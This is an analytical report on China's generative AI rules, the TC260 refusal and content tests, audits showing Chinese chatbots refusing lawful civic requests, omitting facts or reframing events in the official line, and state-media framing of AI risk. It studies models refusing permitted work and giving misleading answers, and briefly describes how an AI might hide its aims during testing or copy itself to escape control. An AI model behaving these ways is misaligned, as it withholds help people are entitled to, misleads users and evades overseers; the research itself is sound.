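If a company discovers that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the content. If it discovers a user doing something illegal with the service, it must restrict or suspend the user, keep the records and report the activity. Regulators can order a company that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

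### The twelve values

The Communist Party announced the core socialist values at its congress in November 2012. There are twelve, in three groups:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

The Party decides what the values on the list mean. They include democracy and freedom, but by democracy the Party means participation under its own leadership, so the list offers less support for letting the public decide about superintelligence than a literal reading would suggest. *China's New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023) predicted that the CAC would interpret the values according to its political priorities.

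The technical standard that companies must work with supports her point. Its list of content that violates the core socialist values repeats the prohibitions in Article 4 almost word for word, and none of them mentions a lack of democracy or freedom. A chatbot that told users ordinary people should have no say over AI would contradict at least one of the twelve values, but its answer would not obviously fall under any of the prohibitions.

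### How the final text differs from the draft

The draft the CAC published on 11 April 2023 was harsher in most respects. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), applied to research and development as well as public services. Generated content had to "reflect" the core socialist values and be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models can guarantee. Every public service needed a security assessment, and a company whose model produced forbidden content had three months to retrain it.

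The final text exempts in-house work and requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It keeps the duty to retrain but drops the deadline. The CAC also removed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a clause on checking users' real identities, although the Cybersecurity Law, which the identity clause cited, stayed in force. Zhang had already called the financial penalties mild, and the other laws the Measures refer to allow much larger fines.

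The final text loosened some of the draft's rules on political content and tightened others. The draft prohibited anything that might upset "economic order or social order". Even a correct forecast that AI will put fifty million people out of work could plausibly do that. The final text drops the phrase and replaces the ban on "false information" with one on false and harmful information. But it also prohibits content that harms the nation's image, national interests or social stability, and it applies Article 4 to users as well as companies.

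Overall, then, the CAC made life easier for developers without giving them more room to discuss politics.

### Turning the duty into a test

Because engineers cannot measure whether a model upholds harmony, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wrote a document that breaks this duty down into things a company can count. The first version, TC260-003, came out in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 followed and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The figures below come from CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

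The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

| What the company measures | Threshold | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" material in a data source | At most 5% | Main text |
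| Training data that passes a manual check of 4,000 items | At least 96% | Reference appendix |
| Training data that passes an automated check of a tenth of the data | At least 98% | Reference appendix |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Reference appendix |
| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Reference appendix |
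| Forbidden questions that the model refuses | At least 95% | Reference appendix |
| Permitted questions that the model refuses | At most 5% | Reference appendix |

GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the appendix with most of the numbers is labelled "for reference", so a company could in theory use other methods. But it needs the regulator to accept its filing, and the standard exists partly to support filing. The 2024 version told companies to submit an assessment report based on its tests. A company that ignored the numbers would take a large commercial risk for no obvious gain. However, CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

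The 5% limit on training sources could remove far more than political material, because a "source" can be an entire web domain. If 6% of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website discuss Taiwan or Xinjiang in ways that count as illegal in China, a company training a model is barred from using any of the site, including its reporting on AI accidents. A forum devoted to AI risk would probably pass, because little of it concerns Chinese politics.

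The 2024 version barred companies from training on any information that China blocks. The 2025 version omits that clause and allows foreign data as long as the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it does not define a reasonable proportion.

The company must filter whatever it collects. Its keyword list needs 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under the core socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums account for only 2,500 entries. The company chooses the other 7,500, so a nervous company can easily add words that no official has asked for.

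Filters also check what users type. The 2024 version of the standard called for measures such as suspension after a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The current one lets each company set and announce its own limit. A curious user has to consider that she could lose her account over a few clumsy questions.

### Refusing neither too little nor too much

To test refusals, the company builds two sets of at least 500 questions each. The first set contains questions that the model must refuse. These have to cover all 17 risks under core socialist values and discrimination, with at least 20 questions on each. The second contains questions that the model must not refuse, including at least 20 on each of these topics:

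- China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs
- gender, age, occupation and health.

Suppose a company puts all 1,000 questions to its model. The model must refuse at least 475 of the 500 forbidden questions (95%) and no more than 25 of the 500 permitted ones (5%). If it refuses 480 forbidden questions and 40 permitted ones, it meets the first requirement but fails the second. The engineers must then get it to answer at least 15 more permitted questions without answering more than five additional forbidden ones.

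The standard allows a smaller test that uses a random sample of at least 300 questions from each set. With 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and at most 15 of the permitted ones. The result depends partly on which questions are drawn. A model that would refuse only 470 of the full 500 forbidden questions, five too few to pass, has about a one-in-six chance of passing on a sample of 300.

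Together, the two limits prevent a model from passing by refusing every question about China. Such a model would score perfectly on the first set but fail badly on the second. If the second set is the minimum size, refusing all 20 questions on the political system would use 20 of the 25 permitted refusals. The model could still pass, but not if it also refused the 20 questions on history.

In a separate test, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company tests the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it. A model could therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 answers contained a listed risk, and the filters in the finished product would be meant to catch those answers.

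A model that must answer questions about the political system without harming the national image or undermining social stability has little room to be critical. The tests do not require it to mention a second view. The official account is the safest answer because it cannot fail the tests, while a balanced answer could. The standard therefore rewards fluent, approved answers on sensitive subjects at least as much as it rewards silence.

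The 2024 version said explicitly that companies should guide their models towards "positive" content. The 2025 text omits that instruction, but companies still have an incentive to follow it. Other tests create a similar incentive, including C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark of general knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval's multiple-choice questions from a compulsory university course on ideology and morality. C-Eval is not part of the filing process, but a model must give the Party's answers to score well on those questions.

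Companies can write their own test questions, and under the 2024 version they could also do the assessment themselves, with senior managers' signatures. This gives them a reason to choose easy questions. The officials' own tests presumably limit this, though a company that doesn't know what officials will ask may prefer to be too strict.

### What "safety" means in the standard

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the standard uses it for everything from obscenity to software backdoors. China Media Project argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see agreement in Chinese companies' promises on AI safety. Seventeen companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them helped draft standards that put political security first.

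This is a good reason to read such promises carefully, but it doesn't show that the companies are insincere about other dangers. A company can worry about both runaway AI and the censor. But because the word "safety" covers both, a citizen who hears that a chatbot has passed its safety assessment may conclude that experts have checked whether people can control it. The assessment covers content, data, privacy and ordinary computer security, but doesn't test whether the model can deceive its operators or copy itself to another machine.

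The 2024 version told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. TC260 may simply have thought it out of place in a document mainly about content.

### Do the prohibitions reach arguments about AI risk?

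None of the 31 risks mentions superintelligence, loss of control or opposition to AI. No regulator is known to have ruled on arguments about these subjects, so applying the categories to them requires interpretation. The following three examples are requests that a user in Chengdu might make of a Chinese chatbot.

**She asks how an AI system could escape human control.** A technical answer would explain that a system might learn to hide its aims during testing, or copy itself to other servers before anyone noticed. Nothing in Article 4 plausibly forbids such an answer. The closest category is false and harmful information, which a regulator would struggle to apply to dangers that TC260 described in 2024.

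The standard could also affect the tone of an answer, because it calls for answers that conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A cautious company might train its model to present human extinction as a remote possibility or a fringe opinion. The user would still get the main argument, and developers in any country might make the same choice.

**She asks whether a particular Chinese laboratory is being reckless.** The answer could fall under several of the risks listed in the standard, including defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. Chinese law gives companies as well as people a right to their reputation. If the laboratory is a national champion, an official could also say that the answer harms the nation's image.

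The chatbot could repeat criticism that the Chinese press has already published, such as its criticism after the Xiaomi crash and the robotaxi failure in Wuhan. Repeating an accusation based on a leak or a foreign report is riskier, because the company would be held responsible for it as the producer. The easiest reply is that there is not enough evidence to judge. This will sometimes be true, but users cannot tell whether it is true in a given case.

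**She asks for an open letter calling on the government to halt state-backed AI until the public agrees.** This is the riskiest of the three requests, though disagreement with a policy is not on the list of prohibited content. Explaining why some people want a halt is probably safe. Writing the letter is harder to defend. The government treats AI as a national interest, and a letter that seeks signatures could bring people together, so an official could call it a threat to national interests or social stability.

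People close to the drafting have applied the categories at least that broadly to other subjects. China Media Project reports that a set of sample test questions, which a key drafting body helped to produce, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. By the same reasoning, a call for a public veto over one of the state's main programmes could also be treated as a threat. But the question set was a commercial supplement to the standard and has no legal force, and none of the examples that China Media Project gives concerns AI.

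Labelling rules would make the letter easier to trace. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated material, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of the files they produce. The hidden label identifies the provider, which may hold records that lead back to the user. The rules help readers recognise fakes, but they also give people a reason not to use a chatbot to write a political appeal.

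Separate rules for human-like AI services, such as companion apps, took effect in July 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026) distinguish these services from ordinary chatbots by their continuing emotional interaction with users. Like ordinary chatbots, they may not produce content that endangers national security or honour, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

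I think the refusal test protects questions about AI policy less than questions about Chinese history. The standard requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or designed to draw out forbidden content. But the 5% limit on refusals applies only to questions that the company puts in its permitted set, and AI policy is not among the topics that the set must cover. A company could therefore train its model to refuse every question about halting AI without those refusals counting against it in the test. Letting the model answer would not help the company pass and would risk a bad answer.

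## How Chinese chatbots answer political questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports how models responded to questions about Chinese politics. One Chinese chatbot described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner who had called for an end to one-party rule, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. It could instead have refused to answer, or given a true account of Liu's life that left out his imprisonment.

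In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, which is a refusal, an error message or a stock reply, from soft censorship, which is an answer that omits or plays down key facts. They use "censorship" loosely, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company meant to leave something out. Users can tell from hard censorship that something is missing, but after soft censorship they may believe they have the whole story.

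### Where the restriction sits

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the web. If censors have removed mentions of an event from the Chinese internet, or the developer filters them out of the collection, the model learns little about it. The developer then trains the model on examples of good and bad answers, which can teach it to avoid certain subjects. Finally, the company that runs the chatbot can add separate software that checks the user's question and the model's reply and can block either.

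Both stages of training shape the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. A copy abroad has the same gaps and habits that the model acquired in training, but it doesn't include the filter, which runs on the company's servers.

The form of a refusal gives some clue to its origin. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. DeepSeek appears to use both methods. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that its programming interface sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk". An earlier study, *R1dacted*, traced censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model to its trained weights as well, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in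 *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Ko (2026) reports in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that R1's censorship also carried over to smaller models that developers had trained on its output.

Most people in China use chatbots through apps with built-in filters, while researchers usually test the models through a programming interface or run downloaded copies. When Pan and Xu tested chatbots by hand, they found that companies also shut down and deleted whole conversations. These tests through interfaces and downloaded copies may therefore understate the restrictions that users in China face.

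### Refusals on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones from OpenAI and Meta. Seven of the nine date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the results describe the first generation of Chinese chatbots better than the current one.

Researchers wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events censored on social media. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order.

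When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. One said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, was a democracy activist. Others avoided the question, such as an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

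Researchers disagree on whether an invented answer, like the one about Liu Xiaobo, is censorship. Pan and Xu count it because it keeps the correct information from the user. Noels and colleagues exclude inventions from their count of refusals because a company is unlikely to steer its model towards making things up. Models from 2023 often invented biographies, even of people no government cared about, so the refusal rates are more reliable evidence of censorship.

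A Chinese model might refuse these questions because it learned from censored Chinese text, rather than because of the legal duty that the Interim Measures place on its developer. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

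Chinese models might also refuse more questions because their technology is weaker or their customers are different. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders that the Chinese press covers openly. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. A model that was weak or generally prone to refusing should have had trouble with both kinds of question.

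This check is limited because the press writes a great deal about the less sensitive subjects, so a model that had merely learned from censored text would also do better on them. Together with the English results, the check still makes missing data unlikely to be the main cause. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause, and they accept that the other explanations may contribute. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the Measures took effect and refused least of the four. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

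Restrictions can affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong stands nearby. Pan and Xu also point out that when a chatbot refuses to discuss a banned subject, people who already know about it lose little, so the refusal mainly harms those who ask because they don't know.

### The same request in Guangzhou and Lyon

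A citizen who wants a say over AI may need help with writing or organising as well as facts. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models respond to requests for such help. Four were Chinese (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6), four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two were small open-weight models.

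They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and peaceful activities. The requests covered 18 policies, including pension reform and rules on online speech. For each policy, the researchers varied three things:

- the place: China, a foreign democracy or an invented town
- the activity: organising other people, or researching and writing alone
- the opinion: for or against the government's policy.

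A request about the minimum wage, for example, had versions set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, and in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. If a model helps with the Lyon version but refuses the Guangzhou one, neither the subject nor the model's general caution can explain the difference.

| English-language requests | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
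|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented town | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others (all places) | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Researching or writing alone (all places) | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was about 62 percentage points higher when the same request was set in China instead of a foreign democracy. Kimi gave a practical framework for a lawful petition in Canada, but when the request involved Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

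Asking for help organising people raised refusals by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused 54% of pro-government requests that involved organising people, compared with 24% of those that involved writing or researching alone. Organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, added only 8 points. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found on social media, where censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

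But the chatbots were less tolerant of criticism than that theory predicts. They refused 42% of requests to research or write alone against the government's policy, and this average includes requests set abroad. They refused 86% of requests set in China, half of which involved no organising. Even if they refused every request to organise there, they must have refused at least 72% of the others. Users who ask in English for help with a policy paper about China will therefore usually be refused, even if they have no plans to organise anyone.

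The models could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests to organise in China. Confusion about what users wanted therefore cannot explain the broad refusals. A more likely reason is the incentive that leads platforms to delete harmless posts, though the experiment cannot confirm that.

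The results for Chinese-language requests matter more for the Chinese public. The effect of organising was almost the same as in English, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 points, to about 20. Instead, the models evaded more often, sending users to official channels or heavily hedging their help in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting evasions as refusals widens the gap between China and foreign countries, but it remains smaller than in English. These results are preliminary because AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody has yet resolved their disagreements.

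American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China. Liu and colleagues don't establish why. Developers might fear that a user who organises a strike in Guangzhou will go to prison, and the same fear could partly explain the Chinese models' behaviour.

The experiment's evidence for political restrictions comes from how the same Chinese model treats matching requests. Its comparison between countries is much weaker. For that comparison, Liu and colleagues used a different set of political requests, such as for help rigging elections or censoring the press, and matched them with harmful but nonpolitical ones. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), since 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce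 a difference at least that large. The difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Answers that leave things out

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare its reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one as a social issue in China.

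Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of its keywords appeared in the answer. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

The 1.9% and the much higher 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek measure different things. If R1 reasoned about a topic and then politely declined to discuss it, Qiu and colleagues would count the reply among the 11%, so that group probably includes both hard and soft censorship.

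Another test compared R1's answers with those that V3, another DeepSeek model, wrote from R1's reasoning. R1's answers used words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "participation" less often, and "innovation" more often. This is weaker evidence, because two models will word an answer differently anyway and V3 may have restrictions of its own. The word "innovation" is also common in most business magazines, not only in People's Daily.

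To measure soft censorship, a researcher needs to know what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as a substitute. They examined 14 models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures in six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out a claim that at least 80% of the models included, such as that a politician had committed a certain crime.

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about foreign ones. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused but often omitted information about Chinese figures. A ranking based only on refusals would make Wenxiaoyan look unusually open.

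Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their results on soft censorship are not clear-cut. In the English test on crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold for only nine of 57 figures born in China. Baidu's answers were short, which left less room for detail, and the models used as the standard were mostly Western.

Even so, Baidu's result shows why the choice of model matters. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models divide into internationally and domestically focused ones. Tests of the models best known abroad may therefore be a poor guide to the answers people in China read.

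### From refusal to reframing

A model can also leave out a fact and give the official version instead. Yang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models for this, seven of them Chinese, all able to answer questions about images. They used 200 images on ten sensitive subjects and, in some tests, gave the models only the subject's name. Two other AI models scored all 21,708 responses, counting refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's account.

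One answer described the column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a "military parade". Another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Because such answers contain no apology or refusal, a search for typical refusal phrases found fewer than 5% of them.

Four successive generations of Qwen changed markedly:

| Qwen model | Refusals | Answers that advanced the official account |
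|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

This is the direction we would expect if developers were responding to the Chinese standard, which limits refusals and rewards fluent, approved answers, but Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation. The four models are all small, come from one company and differ in design. The newer models' answers were also about four times as long, which left more room for a slanted phrase.

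The exact percentages depend on how readers judge framing, and the human raters often disagreed about it. The main AI judge flagged fewer than half of the answers that most human raters considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher.

The language of the question had a clearer effect than the model's country of origin. The models advanced the official account in 16% of answers in Chinese and 6% in English, and every model did so more often in Chinese, including the two non-Chinese ones. The Chinese models advanced it more often overall (13% compared with 4%), but with only nine models this difference was not statistically significant.

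When the researchers named a subject in text instead of showing a picture, 36.5% of the answers advanced the official account and another 25% were refusals. People ask most political questions in text. Because anyone can run these open-weight models without the company's filter, the slant presumably comes from training and would remain wherever the models are run.

### State media in the training data

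The Chinese rules do not apply to an American or French company that serves no one in China, but its model may give answers closer to the Chinese government's position when it responds in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue from six studies that governments already influence models by controlling the press that the models learn from.

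In one study, Waight and colleagues compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result they describe as correlational. They also report on their project page that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

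Chinese press controls would help produce this effect even if they weren't designed with language models in mind, because a developer who collects Chinese web pages gets many copies of the official version and fewer of any other.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models. State media account for up to 17.8% of the web text in some less widely used languages, and the share is highest in Uyghur. The count includes every government's state media, so some of that text may not come from Chinese state media.

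A user in Chengdu who reaches a foreign chatbot through a VPN may therefore still get an answer somewhat close to the official line if she asks in Chinese. Asking in English doesn't reliably help, especially with a Chinese model. Liu and colleagues found more refusals in English. Ko tested DeepSeek with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and passed only answers that acknowledged it; five passed in Chinese but only one in English. Ten questions are too few to support Ko's conclusion that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners, and Ko is a Taiwanese legislator who scored the answers himself.

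### What this predicts for questions about AI risk

None of these audits included questions about loss of control, superintelligence or a halt to AI development. The closest evidence is from Qiu and colleagues, who found no detectable censorship in DeepSeek's answers on 22 technology and science topics, even though censors had removed articles about all of them. They also used "Artificial Intelligence" as one of 20 harmless topics for comparison, but they put only one question about it to one model, and the question didn't mention danger or China. Predictions of how Chinese chatbots would answer questions about AI risk are therefore inferences from how they handle other subjects.

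**An explanation of loss of control.** The legal prohibitions allow a chatbot to explain how AI could escape human control, and the audits suggest that the woman in Chengdu would probably get a useful answer. She doesn't mention a Chinese city or official, or ask for help with organising.

If she asked whether Qwen or a laboratory in Hangzhou had shown signs of the problem, the chatbot would most likely explain the danger in general and say little about Chinese companies or the government's responsibility.

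Suppose she then asks for help with a petition to stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training larger models. Her request has all three features that made refusals more common in the experiment by Liu and colleagues: a Chinese setting, organising, and opposition to government policy. A Chinese chatbot would very probably refuse if she asked in English, while in Chinese it might refuse less bluntly and suggest that she contact the relevant department.

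People who wanted superintelligence sooner would also have trouble getting help with a petition, since the models often refused to organise support for the government. But the refusals would hinder opponents of official policy more, because people who agree with it have less need of a petition.

*DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, its answer supported suppressing the parents' protests and justified limits on press coverage. The stated reason was to prevent false information from causing "unnecessary social panic". A chatbot could apply the same reasoning to an accident at an AI laboratory, although one answer about lead is weak evidence that one would.

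The prediction about the petition could be wrong. Developers may treat the subject as less sensitive than elections or strikes, because a private laboratory is not the government and Chinese officials themselves warn about AI risks. Newer models may also behave differently.

Researchers could test this inference fairly cheaply by adapting the experiment. They would ask the chatbots to explain loss of control over AI, write a critical essay and draft a petition, setting each request in Hangzhou, Lyon and an invented town. They would need to write in Chinese, use the apps that people in China use, and count evasions as well as refusals. If the chatbots helped equally well with the Hangzhou and Lyon petitions, the inference would be wrong.

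## How official media present AI and its risks

Chinese news portals reprint Xinhua, and the safest way for a chatbot company to pass its tests is to stay close to the official account. Much of what an ordinary reader in China learns about AI therefore comes from a fairly small number of officials and state journalists. They write a good deal about AI's dangers, and they choose whom to blame for those dangers and who gets to deal with them.

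### AI as a measure of national strength

Techno-nationalism means treating a technology mainly as a measure and instrument of national strength. It is not unique to China. The political economist Robert Reich wrote about it in 1987 to criticise American efforts to keep inventions from the Japanese.

Official Chinese media draw on the country's history when they present AI. Officials say foreign powers were able to humiliate China in the nineteenth century because it had missed the industrial revolution. Xi Jinping calls the recovery from that period "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" and wants to complete it by the middle of this century. On this view, China risks a second humiliation if it falls behind in a major technology.

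In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a target of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also warned of risks to jobs, privacy and social stability, and promised to keep AI safe and controllable. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that the leadership presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its plans.

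DeepSeek became this story's main success. In January 2025 the little-known company released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for just $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. Feng Ji, who produced the hit Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that the nation's destiny might depend on such an achievement. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, said DeepSeek showed that technological containment did not work. In February state television showed the company's founder among the entrepreneurs invited to meet Xi.

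That version leaves out some facts unfavorable to China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Chinese companies have also relied heavily on American chips.

Official policy has since focused on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to a weekly digest from a Chinese industrial cybersecurity centre, eight ministries issued a further document on AI and consumption in June 2026 that promotes AI phones, computers and connected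 cars. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–30) call for fully implementing AI Plus, greater technological self-reliance and a push to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

At a conference in Chengdu in January 2026, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared competition in AI to a marathon with a blurred finish line. In his view, the winner will be the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its industries, regardless of who makes the breakthroughs, according to Ma (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, an article in the Chinese-language Global Times.

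This affects what Chinese support for AI would mean. A citizen who has heard for years that AI means better diagnoses, smarter factories and a cheaper assistant on her phone may sincerely want more of it. Her support for these uses would not show whether she wants systems that outperform people at nearly everything. A government could pursue national strength through AI Plus without building superintelligence, and a pollster who asked her about "developing AI" could easily mistake her support for AI Plus for consent to superintelligence.

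The official message is about people's welfare as well as national strength. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, summarised Xi's thinking on AI in an essay of September 2026. In Cowhig's translation, he called AI the "main arena of global technological competition" and urged self-reliance, but he also said the ultimate goal of innovation was to meet people's hopes for a better life. American executives can be just as nationalistic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, who argues that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

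### What the coverage consists of

Quotations chosen for their tone can make any press look nationalistic. Content analysis guards against this by classifying many articles by fixed rules.

In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2022), Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer compared discussion of AI on People's Daily's website and on public WeChat accounts, using software that groups articles by the words that tend to occur together. The discussion was mostly optimistic and focused on what AI could do for the economy. They found little sustained criticism in either place, although companies and individuals publish on WeChat alongside official bodies and might have raised objections that a Party newspaper leaves out.

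The study cannot distinguish the effects of censorship from enthusiasm for AI. As with the robotaxi comments, the sample could not include deleted posts. A company that sells AI will also praise it without any order from the Propaganda Department. The research predates ChatGPT and most public discussion of AI systems that might escape control.

For comparison, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined 760 articles published at about the same time by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement, and about a third of the sources came from industry. A free press can evidently give its readers a rather promotional picture of AI too, though British readers could at least find the critics elsewhere.

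### Dangers for the state to manage

Three frames recur when Chinese officials and state media write about AI risk.

| Frame | Source of the danger | Who should act | What readers may lose sight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem the state can manage | Technical flaws and outdated rules | Regulators, standards bodies and companies | The option of not building a system |
| Hostile foreign misuse | Foreign spies, hackers and armies | Security agencies and domestic industry | The same faults in Chinese models |
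| A threat to political security | Rumours, deepfakes and online campaigns | The Party and internet regulators | Citizens' own reasons for objecting |

The first is the most common in writing on law and regulation. The amended Cybersecurity Law puts support for AI research, data and computing power in the same article as ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The Global Times' Chinese site carried an official account by Jin Xin that presents this combination as the way to keep AI "healthy". On the same site, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes a system in which Party committees lead, the government takes responsibility, companies cooperate and the public participates. She lists the public last, and its role is to help carry out a policy that others have settled.

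Chinese-language articles in this frame can be frank about technical faults. At the Chengdu conference, Wu said that nobody can remove every weakness from the computers AI runs on, and that large models will always make some things up. Ma adds data pollution, opaque reasoning and "ideological infiltration". *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* (Yang Qingfeng, 2026), published in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, discusses risks that include collusion between AI agents. Yang argues that regulators who act only after the event will struggle to deal with these risks.

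Official media nearly always conclude that China needs better governance so that it can use more AI. Wu described a "trust barrier" in which people won't dare to use AI until they know how safe it is, and regulators won't dare to regulate it until they know how to measure its safety. He was treating the public as customers whose confidence the industry has to earn. That gives companies a reason to make their products safe, since worried customers stay away. But customers can only decline to use a product, which won't protect them if someone else builds a superintelligence.

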